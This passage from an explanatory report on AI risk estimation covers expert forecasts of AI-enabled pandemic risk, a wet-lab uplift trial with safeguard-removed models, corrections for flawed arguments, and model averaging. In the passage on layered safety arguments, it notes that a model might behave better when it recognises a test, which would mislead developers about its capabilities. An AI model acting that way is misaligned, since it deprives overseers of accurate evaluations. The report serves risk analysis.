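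The conditions also differ. The panel also considered a case closer to Righetti's, in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza. The median expert put the risk in that case at 1.25%, or 0.4% if developers prevented users from getting around safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

The estimates also have common origins. Righetti is the second author of the panel study (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), and he thanks Williams and the institute for helping to run the survey for his own report. His evidence includes forecasting data and interviews with experts in biosecurity, a small field where different projects tend to consult the same people. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed his report and gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1% rising to 0.6%, but they were responding to his analysis. $\rho$ is therefore well above zero,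 and the agreement between the estimates is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be.

### Testing one step with a trial

Nobody can test either estimate as a whole, but researchers can test single steps. Jackson and colleagues call this partial validation and suggest using randomised trials. They would compare a trial's result with the model's prediction before adding the result to the model, because a model that already includes a result will naturally match it.

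The nonprofit Active Site ran a trial of this kind with the AI models of mid-2025. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 6.6% of the internet group (about five people) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of the group with AI (about four people).

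Before the results were known, 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists forecast them. Their median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

With so few successes, the true effect of AI could lie anywhere from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. This range narrowly excludes the 10-point improvement that Righetti's scenario assumes, so the models of mid-2025 probably didn't meet his condition, at least for novices with eight weeks and minimal instructions. His 1.0% estimate assumes a model that does meet it, so the trial doesn't test that estimate. Current models are also much more capable than those in the trial.

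After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without. So a fivefold increase in the success rate would roughly double their original estimate, whereas in Righetti's model an elevenfold rise in the number of capable people raises the risk sevenfold. The two estimates are for different events, which could explain the gap without any disagreement about how much skill matters. If half of the forecasters' 0.3% comes from accidents and states, which novices' skill would not affect, the other half has to rise from 0.15% to 0.55%, nearly fourfold.

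Another discrepancy is harder to explain. The first panel put the risk for 2028 at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test, which most of the panel did not expect until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, so by the panel's reasoning the risk should then have been 1.5%. Yet the people surveyed for the Active Site trial later that year initially put it at 0.3%. They were mostly or entirely different people, and the definition of the outbreak had changed slightly. But the first panel's experts and generalists had given similar answers, so the choice of people seems unlikely to explain a fivefold gap. Estimates of what the risk would be if AI gained an ability may be a poor guide to what forecasters will believe once AI has it.

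### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Cross-checks find some errors and leave others. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out what the remaining errors mean for very small probabilities. An assessor who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion has really estimated it on the condition that the argument behind the number is sound. Call that estimate $p$, the chance that the argument is flawed $f$, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed $q$. The argument is either sound or it isn't, so the overall chance of catastrophe is

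$$(1-f)\,p + f\,q.$$

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The chance of a flawed argument and a catastrophe together is then one in a million. That is a thousand times the original one-in-a-billion estimate, so refining that estimate would be a waste of effort.

A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if every paper received the scrutiny of the top journals, and a paper can be badly wrong without being retracted. Ord and colleagues split an argument into theory, model and calculation, each of which can fail separately. Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he underestimated the age of the Earth, because nobody knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle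 Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

Their main case is a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. One analysis put the chance that it would create a planet-destroying form of matter below two in a billion a year. The argument had about 30 steps, and if each had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a flaw. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be there to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. After correcting for this, they put the risk lower, below one in a trillion. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, which is one reason $q$ is hard to estimate.

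Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it, and this is the method's main weakness. Someone who wants an alarming answer can choose a large value. Uncertainty about an argument could also lower an estimate, though an estimate of one in a billion has hardly any room to fall. Ord and colleagues also apply the correction to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and assessors should take estimates at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk becomes about one in ten million.

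Most estimates of AI risk are not that small, and the correction can raise or lower them. For example, someone who sees a 50% chance that the 12.8% estimate of loss of control rests on a bad model, and who would estimate 2% without that model, should arrive at 7.4%. The correction matters more when a developer claims that something is practically impossible. Suppose the payments company calculates a one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing more than $50,000 in one transfer, because its bank refuses transfers above that amount. If there is a 1% chance that the limit does not work as the company thinks (it may not cover foreign accounts, for example), and a 1% yearly chance of such a loss in that case, the total yearly chance is about one in 10,000. The company should test the limit before refining its calculation.

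Ord and colleagues prefer to back up an argument with a second one that would hold even if the first failed. Physicists did this when they assessed whether black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider could be dangerous. They argued that any black holes would evaporate at once. If that was wrong, stable black holes would keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones without doing harm. If that was wrong too, any that could consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. An AI developer can similarly argue that a model cannot carry out an attack and that, if it can, the safeguards would stop it. This case is much weaker if one mistake could undermine both arguments. For example, if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the developer could underestimate its capabilities and overestimate the safeguards.

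### Averaging models and reporting disagreement

When several models remain plausible, an analyst can combine them. Bayesian model averaging weights each model's forecast by the probability that the model is right, given the data $D$:

$$P(y \mid D) = \sum_k P(y \mid M_k, D)\,P(M_k \mid D), \qquad P(M_k \mid D) \propto P(D \mid M_k)\,P(M_k).$$

In the payments example, suppose the event tree, the network and the test-updated estimate start with equal weights and the data are the other firms' single payout. If the firms report every payout, the test-updated estimate gets 99.7% of the weight and the average is 0.27 a year. If they report only a quarter of them, the tree gets 32%, the network 14% and the test-updated estimate 54%, and the average is 0.68 a year. The answer depends on how much the firms report, so averaging has not settled the disagreement.

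Jackson and colleagues recommend such ensembles and point to weather forecasting, where model averaging gives well-calibrated probabilities. Weather forecasters can set their weights by checking thousands of forecasts against what happened. Analysts of AI catastrophes have no such record, so their weights continue to reflect their initial opinions. The method also assumes that one of the models on the list is right, which brings back Orzack and Sober's objection, and it counts two near-copies of the same model as separate models.

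Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement on a ranking may be enough for many decisions, even when the amounts differ. But models can rank the same options differently. Suppose the payments company can buy either a filter that stops every forgery made with weak tools or one that stops half of those made with strong tools. The event tree treats all forgeries alike, so the weak-tools filter ranks higher because it removes half of them, while the other removes a quarter. In the network, the ranking reverses, because the weak-tools filter prevents only 3% of payouts and the other prevents 49%. If a ranking stays the same after such a change of structure, the company has some reason to trust it, but still can't use the ranking alone to decide whether the better filter is worth its price.

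An analyst whose methods disagree should report the separate estimates and not just their average, along with what they have in common, where the gap comes from, whether it affects the decision and what would narrow it. For the payments company this fits in a paragraph:

The company probably pays between 0.1 and 1.5 forged invoices a year. The event tree (1.0) and the network (1.48) rest on the same guesses, so they should count as little more than one estimate. Tests of the agent suggest 0.27, but real forgeries may be harder to spot than the test ones. Five similar firms report 0.1, but nobody knows how many forged payouts they miss. The $60,000 safeguard is worth buying if the true number is above 0.78. Auditing paid invoices at those firms and counting the forgeries their reviewers caught would probably settle the question.
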